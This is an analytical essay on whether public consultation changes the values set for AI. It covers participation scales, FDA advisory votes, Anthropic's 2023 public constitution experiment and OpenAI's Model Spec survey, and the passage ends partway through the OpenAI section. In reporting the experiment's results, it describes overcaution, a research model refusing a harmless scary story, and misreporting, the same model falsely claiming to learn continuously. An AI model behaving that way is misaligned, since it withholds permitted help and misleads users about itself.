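# Consultation or decision rights: does advice from affected people change the values set for AI?

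## Consultation, decision rights and how to tell whether advice changed a decision

The people who build or run an AI system decide what it should do, what it should refuse and which aim takes priority when two conflict. A company does this for its chatbot, and a city government does it for software that flags benefit claims for a fraud check. This is called value-setting, and it includes deciding whether to use a system at all. The affected population is everyone who bears the consequences, including people who never use the system, such as a claimant whose file the software flags. Companies and governments now often ask affected people, or the general public, for their views on these choices, but they let them make the choices much less often.

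Suppose the company is deciding how far a chatbot may go in trying to change a user's political opinions. It surveys 2,000 users, and most of them want the chatbot to stay out of politics. The company reads the results, concludes that people mainly dislike persuasion they didn't ask for, and writes a rule that lets the chatbot argue for a party on request. The company hasn't broken a promise, because it only promised to listen.

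Suppose the company instead convenes a citizen panel, a group that resembles the population, studies a question and gives its view. The company announces that it will adopt the panel's rule as written unless the rule fails one of a short list of published tests, for example by breaking election law, and that it will name the test if it rejects the rule. Or it could give up that veto, so that the panel's rule goes into the chatbot even if every manager thinks it is a mistake. The survey and both panels might well produce the same rule, in which case the choice of arrangement would affect the chatbot only if the company disliked that rule.

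The survey is a form of consultation, which means asking for views that the deciding body may use, reinterpret or set aside. The deciding body is the company, agency or council that has the last word when others only advise. The panel whose rule binds has a decision right, which is formal power to settle a question or block a proposal. The panel that faces a limited veto falls between the two, because the company keeps the last word but can use it only for certain reasons. Committee authority is a decision right that a standing body holds and exercises by vote or agreement. The right belongs to the committee as a whole, so the other members can outvote a lone patient or worker. A committee can also vote without having this authority. For example, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committees vote on new drugs, but the agency is free to ignore every vote.

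Arguments about participation tend to conflate who takes part, what power they hold and what effect they have. "The public was involved" could mean affected people, a representative sample or a room of experts, and these groups overlap less than one might expect. If a fraud-screening system affects one resident in a hundred, a panel of 100 people that mirrors the city will include about one affected person. Experts may understand the system's error rates well without ever being affected by an error. A typology by Fung, cited in Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), already separates who participates from how they deliberate and what authority they hold. Effect needs separate evidence, because people sometimes change a decision without having any power over it, and having power doesn't guarantee that they will.

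### Scales of power

The best-known scale comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" the people they claim to involve. Arnstein counts neither as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism. Placation gives citizens seats or a standing advisory role, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens some or all of the decision-making power.

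Arnstein called consultation on its own a sham, because it offers no assurance that anyone will take the views into account. Yet one of her examples shows consultation changing a decision. In Denver, planners for a federal anti-poverty programme assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and that their shops were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the consumer education and set up credit institutions. The account comes from the programme's technical director, so it should be treated with some caution, but the starting plan is known, the objection is clear and the outcome differed from the plan. Arnstein also warned that the ladder is a simplification, that neither citizens nor powerholders form a single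 bloc, and that the real world might have 150 rungs.

Practitioners more often use the spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). It has five levels, inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower, each with a promise to the public. At "consult", the organisation promises to keep people informed, to listen to and acknowledge their concerns, and to tell them how their input influenced the decision. This gives the public no power, but an organisation that kept the last part of the promise would have to publish much of what an outsider needs to check whether the advice mattered. At "empower", the organisation promises to implement whatever the public decides. Public bodies often can't promise this. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* notes that agencies generally may not delegate their decision authority. Practitioners in a Canadian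 review, summarised in IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, asked for stronger promises to the public and for a rethink of the terms "Consult" and "Empower".

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scale specific to AI, the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Control passes in steps from a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, to a democratic process, much as it passes from driver to machine in a car. The paper defines a democratic process by a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. The process receives a remit (the question it has to answer) and a constituent population (the people it stands for), and it produces a decision. The paper's worked example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, so the chatbot rule fits that example directly.

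| Level | What the democratic process can do | The persuasion rule |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The company decides alone. | Company staff write the rule. |
| L1 | Inform the decision. The company chooses when to ask, what to ask and how to read the answer. | A panel makes recommendations, and staff turn them into a rule as they see fit. |
| L2 | Specify the decision in full. The result takes effect by default, and the company can amend or veto it only through a procedure or criteria that it set in advance. | The panel writes the rule itself, and the rule stands unless the company uses that veto. |
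| L3 | Bind the company. There is no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the remit. | The panel's rule goes in as written unless a pre-established check finds it infeasible. |
| L4 | Start without an invitation. The company commits in advance to run a binding process whenever a stated condition arises. | The planned release of a new model, say, triggers a new binding process. |
| L5 | Govern the process too. A system of checks and balances decides when and how to use democratic processes in this domain. | Democratic bodies also decide when the rule comes up for revision and how to revise it. |

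The company's survey was L1, and the two versions of the panel were L2 and L3. The step from L3 to L4 matters because a company at L3 must obey the panel's answer but still chooses whether to ask, so it can hold binding votes on minor matters and never consult anyone on major ones. At L4, the company no longer has that choice within the domain it has named.

One organisation can operate at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues put the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4 and its broader policy opinions at L1. They describe Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a publicly written constitution as arguably a move from L0 to L1. They add that Meta did not design the Oversight Board to be democratically representative. A body can therefore have binding power without democratic standing. A company can also limit how long an L3 commitment lasts, for example to two years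 or until a model passes a certain benchmark.

On this account, giving a process more power may bind everyone to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if an organised group can game the process. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want the process assessed before anyone moves it up the scale. They ask whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether their output is concrete enough to implement. They also ask whether the company is technically and legally able to bind itself, and whether the public knows of the process and accepts it.

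In Arnstein's account, surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that a free prepaid health insurance plan was an option. If the survey had been binding, the neighbourhood would have got playgrounds. Arnstein herself blames officials' control of the options and wants residents to have more power. Ovadya and colleagues would fix the process before making it binding. The two remedies are compatible, but a company that wants to keep its power can always delay making the process binding by finding something else to fix.

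### Testing for influence

None of these scales measures what a process changed. To find that out for a particular decision, one needs to establish:

- What the deciding body intended before it asked. A dated draft or budget is good evidence; the same body's later recollection is weak evidence.
- What the advisers asked for, preferably in their own words and not in the deciding body's summary.
- What the deciding body finally did, down to the text of the rule or the settings of the system.
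- What else could explain any difference, such as a court ruling, a press investigation, new data, a change of government or a plan that already existed.

Evidence of an organisation's starting position is often the hardest to find, because organisations rarely publish the plan they would have followed if nobody had objected. Without that evidence, an observer can tell whether the final decision matches the advice (uptake), but not whether the decision would have been different without the advice (influence).

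An agency can follow most of the advice it receives even if the advice changes few of its decisions. Suppose an agency asks a committee for advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and follows it in 88, but would have decided the same way without the advice in 85 of those. Suppose also that the advice made no difference in the other 12 cases. Uptake is then 88%, but influence is 3%, because the advice changed only three decisions. The committee and the agency initially disagreed on 15 decisions, and the committee prevailed in three of them. Three out of 15 is the figure that shows how much weight the advice carried. It can't be inferred from the 88%, because a different agency could also follow its advisers 88 times and have changed its mind in 40 of those cases.

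Uptake can also understate the panel's influence. Suppose the company planned to let its chatbot argue politics with anyone, the panel asked for a complete ban, and the company decided to allow political persuasion only on request. The panel's advice would count as rejected, even though it changed the rule.

The influence of decision rights is also hard to judge. If a company knows that a panel can block an aggressive rule, it may never propose one. A record with no vetoes could therefore mean that the panel had a great deal of influence or none, and only evidence about what the company would otherwise have proposed can show which.

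### What the FDA's record can show

The 88 in the hypothetical comes from a study of FDA advisory committees. Before the FDA decides on a drug, it can convene a committee made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, with some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee usually votes, but the vote doesn't bind the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare a vote with the agency's later action in 298 of those meetings, and the two agreed in 262, or 88%.

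For first approvals of new drugs, how often the FDA's decisions match its advisory committees' votes depends on when the decisions are counted. One year after each vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs with a positive vote and was still withholding approval from 88% of those with a negative one. By the end of November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a positive vote (97%) and was withholding approval from 40 of the 60 with a negative vote (67%). Approvals had continued in both groups, which raised agreement with the positive votes and lowered agreement with the negative ones. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New trial results can arrive in that time, so a late approval may not mean that the FDA overruled the committee, although it usually didn't consult the committee again before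 approving the drug.

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. It also approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before the trial results that its advisers had voted to wait for. These cases show that the FDA makes the final decision. Neither they nor the percentages show how often the advisers changed the agency's mind, because the data cover votes and outcomes but not what the agency was inclined to do before each vote.

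Daval and colleagues acknowledge competing explanations for the agreement. The advisers may often convince the agency, they may be good at predicting a decision it was going to make anyway, or the agency may organise the committee in a way that favours the result it wants. A good part of the agreement probably arises because advisers and officials look at the same trial data, and both find strong results convincing.

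The agency also chooses which questions to put to a committee, and it has put fewer over time. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and those on first approvals fell from 26 to eight. The 88% figure understates how readily the FDA would agree with its advisers in general if it asks mainly when it's truly unsure, and overstates it if it asks mainly when it expects support. A later scoping review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the agency as strategic about when and how it seeks outside input. That could reasonably explain the decline, but Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings and disruption from the pandemic, and their data can't show which explanation is right. The study also provides little evidence about affected people in particular, because it didn't separate the votes of patient representatives from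 those of the experts.

### How a system works, and whether to have it

Advice can change many details of a decision without changing its main point. Users might get a company to make its chatbot label its political arguments, cite sources and stop when asked, but still have no say in whether the company offers a chatbot that argues politics. Both kinds of influence count, but a long list of accepted suggestions about details can make a consultation look more powerful than it was, especially if the larger question was never open.

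In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. They sorted participation into four modes: consulting people, including them in discussion of options that others had set, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. Most projects only consulted people, and one interviewee said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight took any input on the model itself, such as its features, its objective or the threshold at which it flags a case. Eight involved people with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74 of the 80, the project leads picked the participants.

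None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the sample included only projects that were about AI from the start, as Delgado and colleagues acknowledge. If a community had persuaded a city not to buy an algorithm, there would have been no design paper to include. But the interviews, which don't depend on this selection, also showed that organisations often let people discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to deploy it. The interviewees mostly blamed deadlines, budgets and orders from superiors, and several had wanted to give participants more say than they could.

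Later work mostly agrees. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and concluded that commercial priorities are the main driver of stakeholder involvement in practice. Their study adds evidence about companies, which a collection of research papers covers thinly. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes people giving short-term input at a single stage while experts keep control of problem definition and deployment, and *The Right to AI* (2025) finds that many projects share knowledge more readily than power. Both titles reappear as chapters of Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) adds that AI governance frameworks rarely contain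 a mechanism that ties community input to changes in the system.

*Voices in the Loop*, the newest large collection, can show that stronger arrangements than consultation exist, but it can't show that empty consultation has become rare. Mushkani catalogues 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as led by communities and only six as public consultation. In 85 projects, participants helped define the problem. But a project could enter the catalogue only if public documents showed a way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. Mushkani also cautions that the numbers describe the catalogue and not the field. Even among these projects, few let participants work on the model itself, with 16 involving them in training and nine in model development. Mushkani classes only three as co-governance, where power is formally shared.

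## Anthropic's public constitution of 2023 and what reached Claude

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow and trained a research model on their answers. It trained a second model on rules its own staff had written and kept everything else the same. The company published both sets of rules and compared the two models, so the effect of the public's answers on the research model is fairly easy to see. Their effect on Claude is harder to trace and seems to have been small.

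### What a constitution does in training

A language model trained on a huge body of text needs more training before it behaves like an assistant. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model makes some of these comparisons. It receives two answers to the same prompt and a principle, such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The principles come from a written list called the constitution. Anthropic uses the model's choices to train a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

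A principle of this kind influences the model over many comparisons, rather than serving as a law that someone checks each answer against, and an idea that appears several times in the list has more influence. In the 2023 experiment the principles shaped only how the models handled potentially harmful requests, while both models learned helpfulness from the same set of human comparisons. Even a constitution written entirely by the public would therefore have left much of the chatbot's behaviour as Anthropic had made it.

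### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. Participants decided which statements to propose and how to vote, and researchers from the two organisations decided everything else.

The researchers hired a survey company to find 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but the company couldn't track race. They admitted only people who had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The sample therefore probably leaned towards people who were already interested in AI. The researchers assumed that the filter wouldn't bias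 the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but hearing of a product takes much less interest than talking about the technology. The filter also excluded people who had never thought about chatbots, even if their employer was about to install one.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements as examples for the first participants, drawing seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution, either whole or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because the final pool held 275 statements, but these nine account for some of the overlap between the two constitutions.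 Anthropic didn't impose them, since participants voted for them.

Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. They couldn't discuss the statements with one another.

The researchers then moderated the submissions under criteria they had set in advance. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant, reworded some statements so they could keep them, and ended up with about a quarter of the submissions. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible technical judgement in 2023, but it also meant that participants couldn't vote on a question about values. Anthropic now addresses that question in its 2026 constitution, where it discusses whether Claude should alert the authorities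 if it finds that a business using it is committing a massive fraud. Anthropic's answer is that Claude should generally raise concerns or decline to continue instead.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while one supported by 70% of each group scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the groups are the same size, both statements have 70% support overall, but the less divisive one scores higher.

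To decide how many public statements to include, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the number because they knew their training method could handle a text of that kind. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have defended other cut-offs.

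A threshold that high mostly admits statements that nearly everyone accepts. One seed statement would have had the AI put the common good above individual rights, another would have had it put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed. The principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" was included. Huang and colleagues take the broad agreement as a hopeful sign, and on the median statement one side led by 75 percentage points. But they acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The public constitution doesn't rank its principles, so the model had to settle any conflict between them. Participants therefore had no say in which principle should prevail, which is a large part of setting values.

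Three researchers next merged statements that made the same point, working separately and then agreeing on a version. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. They reasoned that people may have repeated an idea only because they hadn't seen someone else's version. But repetition adds weight in training, so the merging discarded some information about what participants cared about most. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

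The process produced 75 principles. One came from three statements about disability, all submitted by participants rather than supplied as seeds. Under this principle, the model should prefer answers that show understanding of disabled people and adapt to their needs.

### How the constitutions and the models differed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles alongside the 58 in the company's own version and estimates that the two share roughly half of their concepts and values. Participants emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's staff did. They also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while the staff mostly described what it should avoid. The staff version has more about an AI's possible desire for power or self-preservation. It also covers topics missing from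 the public version, such as whether an answer is suitable for children and whether the chatbot sounds like a doctor.

The public constitution also has no principle against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, although Anthropic's has four and one of the seed statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. This omission matters more for the question of who should decide, because the sample was American and people in those cultures had no vote. If the public constitution had replaced Anthropic's, they would have lost a protection that the company's staff had given them.

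Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, using the same data and settings, and ran both through standard tests. The last two rows of the table are Elo scores, which the researchers calculated from 500 comparisons by human raters for each pair of models. A score of zero equals that of Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model already available to the public.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
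|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two models were equally capable, and raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.) A policy memo, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), describes the models as equally harmless, which is a little generous to the public version.

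The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test whose questions don't contain enough information to answer, to check whether each model fell back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race, religion and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. They give these scores only in a chart. They also had only one model for each constitution, so it's hard to know how much of the gap another training run would reproduce, and they had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles.

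The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with the answers of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were closer to the liberal end, but the model trained on the public constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. The likely reason is that participants had asked for impartiality, so this model declined to give an opinion more often.

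Two of the researchers also wrote prompts intended to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other replied that it had no view on controversial claims. Some of the differences were for the worse. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked if it could learn new things, the public model claimed that it was continuously learning and getting smarter, while the other correctly replied that it didn't learn from its conversations. Participants presumably wanted the chatbot to improve rather than to claim falsely that it was improving. Huang and colleagues say that they could have shown participants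 examples of model behaviour, which might have revealed problems like this before anyone voted.

### What reached Claude

In the December 2023 memo, Anthropic called the work an experiment and said the version of Claude then in production used the constitution written by its own staff. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In the model card, the technical document that accompanies a release, it said it had added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and that the principle came from its research on Collective Constitutional AI.

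The disability principle is better evidence of influence than most consultations leave. Anthropic's published constitution had no principle on disability, participants asked for one without a prompt from the seed statements, and the company credited the research when it added one. But the model card didn't give the principle's wording. Participants had asked for a chatbot that is accessible to disabled people and understands them, which is not quite the same as "disability rights". Without a comparison of Claude 3 with and without the principle, outsiders can't tell whether it changed any of Claude's answers.

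The disability principle is also the only addition that Anthropic credited to the experiment. Roughly half the public constitution had no close counterpart in Anthropic's version, so the company had dozens of other principles to choose from. Objectivity would have been the more obvious choice if Anthropic had gone by what participants raised most often. It may have picked disability because of the bias results, or because the principle was uncontroversial and filled a clear gap. Anthropic hadn't committed to any rule for choosing, so it didn't owe participants an explanation.

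### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from a list of principles. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the constitution Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. Most of it explains how Anthropic wants Claude to weigh competing considerations, and a short list of hard constraints states what Claude must never do.

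According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Dozens of other employees commented, including Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Alex Tamkin. All three had worked on the 2023 experiment, so some of its lessons may have carried over informally. Anthropic also names and thanks 17 outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, several AI safety researchers, a Catholic priest and a bishop. The acknowledgements mention no citizen panel or public survey.

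Several Claude models also gave feedback on drafts and often wrote first-draft text. Anthropic promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it and says it wants more formal ways to collect Claude's views. It makes no similar promise to users or the wider public. Anthropic has a practical reason for this strange contrast, since it thinks values that Claude endorses will hold up better than values merely imposed on it.

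Anthropic also keeps final control over the constitution, which it writes and can revise without approval from any outside body. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it called the document the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, which means that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Under the constitution, if Anthropic, a business customer and a user want different things from Claude on a matter of safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes get the final say.

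*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the *California Law Review*'s website, objects to this arrangement. It argues that the constitution's answer to who decides is "Anthropic decides", and that such a thorough document appears to settle matters that should stay open to public debate. The first point is plainly right. The second is weaker, because publishing the reasoning gives critics more to argue with than keeping the rules private would, and Anthropic lists several problems it considers unsolved. Anthropic also says that publication lets people give useful feedback, but it doesn't say there that it will report what it did with that feedback, a promise included even at the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum.

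The disability principle survives only in a general form. The sections on helpfulness, ethics and harm don't mention disability. In the closest passages, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the "protection of vulnerable groups" and the equal treatment of all individuals, and forbids it to help a business discriminate illegally against users. This isn't good evidence that Anthropic rejected the principle, since it dropped most of its other one-line principles at the same time. Anthropic also says that it uses some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, and these could include a rule about disability.

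The new text closely matches the participants' larger demand. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions by default. But there's little evidence that the participants influenced this passage. Anthropic doesn't attribute it to them, and a company that sells to customers of all political views has its own good reasons to want an even-handed chatbot.

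In its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) questioned nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and published results the following June. When respondents chose their top three hopes for AI, the most common were curing diseases (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%). The most common fear was job loss, at 64%. The survey had more than 50 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, but Anthropic says it wants to understand how the public thinks and feels about AI, whereas in 2023 it asked people to propose rules and vote on them. Anthropic does not appear to have said that any public input process since 2023 affected the constitution, though it could have used what it learned without announcing it.

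### A research project or a lost opportunity

On one reading of this history, Anthropic never meant the public constitution to govern Claude. It called the project an experiment from the start, and its original post described the work as "very preliminary efforts". Huang and colleagues warn against treating their participants' views as the will of the American public. Anthropic also had good reasons not to put all 75 principles into a product that people use around the world. On this reading, the research showed that the method can work, Claude gained one principle, and Anthropic broke no promise.

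The other reading is that public input has little effect when the developer hasn't committed to using it. Anthropic had invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and told them in the instructions that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Anthropic did use the rules to train a chatbot, as it had said it would, but many participants could reasonably have thought it meant the one it was selling. It is also harder to blame technical obstacles, because the public model was as capable as the other one and less biased. Anthropic promoted the method as a way to find blind spots, and it could have tested more of the public principles in Claude, or at least explained why it didn't.

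The first reading is right about what Anthropic intended, but the second may also be right. A company that runs a consultation as research can keep whatever it likes, and Anthropic kept very little that anyone can identify. That fits the tentative L1 rating Ovadya and colleagues gave the experiment. We can't tell from one case how much more a commitment would have changed. The experiment suggests that a fully binding vote would have been a mistake with this sample and process, since it would have given Claude the rule against scary responses and removed the protections for people in non-Western cultures.

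Before the vote, Anthropic could have made a more limited promise to adopt each principle above the cut-off unless the principle failed a published test, and to give a written reason for each one it left out. The rule about scary responses would probably have failed a test of whether it made Claude refuse harmless requests. The principle about balanced information might well have passed, and if Anthropic had still left it out, participants could have disputed its written reason.

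## OpenAI's public survey on the Model Spec, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how an AI model should answer sensitive requests. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, and then edited the document. This changed the rules for the models OpenAI sells, whereas Anthropic had tested its public constitution on a research model. OpenAI also gave reasons for rejecting two proposals that many participants supported. Because the earlier rules were public, outsiders know what they were before the survey.

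### Which rules users can change for themselves

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, opened a two-week public comment period. The Spec combines broad goals, specific rules and short sample conversations with a right and a wrong answer. OpenAI trains and tests its models against the rules, but the models don't follow all of them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it usually writes the rules for zero to three months ahead.

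Instructions to a model can conflict. For example, a shop might build a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model and tell it not to discuss competitors, and a customer might then ask about one. OpenAI settles such conflicts by giving every rule and instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. The table follows the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025. "Developers" are businesses and programmers, like the shop, who build on OpenAI's models.

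| Level | Who can override it in a conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, including OpenAI | The model must never produce sexual content involving minors. |
| System | OpenAI, through its own messages to the model | The model should not write erotica, except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts. |
| Developer | OpenAI and the developer | The shop's chatbot doesn't bring up competitors. |
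| User | Developers and users, if they say so explicitly | The model doesn't insult people, but a user can ask it for a "roast". |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | The model avoids swearing, but a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to change that. |

Survey participants had the least chance of changing the rules that they couldn't change in any other way. A user who dislikes a guideline can tell the model to do something else, but one who dislikes a root rule has to persuade OpenAI. OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules, especially those at the top level, which it then called "platform".

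There is a reasonable case for this, because many top-level rules protect someone other than the user. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user wants a letter that exploits his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. The model must refuse, which protects John. Participants in the survey ranked answers by their own preference. Unless they imagined themselves in John's place, their rankings would show what they want a chatbot to do for them, but not what they want to prevent other people from doing with it.

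### How the survey worked

OpenAI ran pilot studies before the main study. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it said that around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that early insights from them had informed some changes to the Spec, but it didn't identify the changes. In the main study, described in *Collective alignment* (August 2025), participants judged examples and didn't comment on the Spec itself.

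About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that these criteria biased the sample, and that 1,000 people is a small group to represent the world.

Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, chosen by OpenAI, on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One published example is a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed. It is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a partial copy of the post. Participants saw four answers to each prompt. The researchers generated three to cover different realistic opinions on how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants ranked the answers, explained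 their choices, scored a list of ready-made criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own.

By showing participants example answers, OpenAI avoided a problem with Anthropic's rule against scary responses, which participants had approved without seeing its effects. But OpenAI didn't show participants the rules, so someone else had to work out which rule their rankings implied. A participant who ranked the explicit Santorini story first might have wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for any adult, or only in literary fiction, or might just have thought it was the best written of the four answers.

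### Why the 80% agreement is hard to interpret

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker. It used a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before it answers, to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

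OpenAI reported that people "largely agree with the Spec". The participants hadn't reviewed the Spec, so the study measured how well their rankings agreed with a model's interpretation of it.

The 80% is probably the share of pairs in which the participant and the ranker preferred the same answer, since OpenAI's list of limitations refers to "pairwise preferences". A ranker that ordered the answers at random would agree with a participant about half the time. Four answers make six pairs, so an 80% score would mean a little over one disagreement per prompt (0.2 × 6 = 1.2). A disagreement over the order of the top two answers matters more than one over the bottom two, because it means the participant and the ranker differ on what ChatGPT should say.

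The choice of prompts also affects the figure. OpenAI picked contested topics, which probably lowered agreement compared with everyday requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. A different set of contested topics could have produced a higher or lower figure, and there is no reason to treat this set as the standard one.

The ranker is a bigger problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. It might therefore have favoured an answer because people tend to like such answers, even where the Spec gave no reason to. One could test for this by running the ranker without the Spec, or with a very different one. If it still agreed with participants nearly 80% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement. The rules can also be read in more than one way. OpenAI gives the example of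 the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could justify several different rankings. GPT-5 Thinking also decided which conversations were relevant to which part of the Spec, so the agreement figures for individual topics depend on its judgement of relevance as well as its rankings.

Even a perfectly accurate survey would show only how far people agreed with rules OpenAI had already written. That agreement would not show that OpenAI had adopted respondents' views or been influenced by them. The survey could influence the Spec only through what OpenAI did about the disagreements.

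### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI distinguished clarifications from changes of principle. A clarification rewords the Spec where it already supported what participants wanted but was unclear. A change of principle would have the model do something the existing principles don't support.

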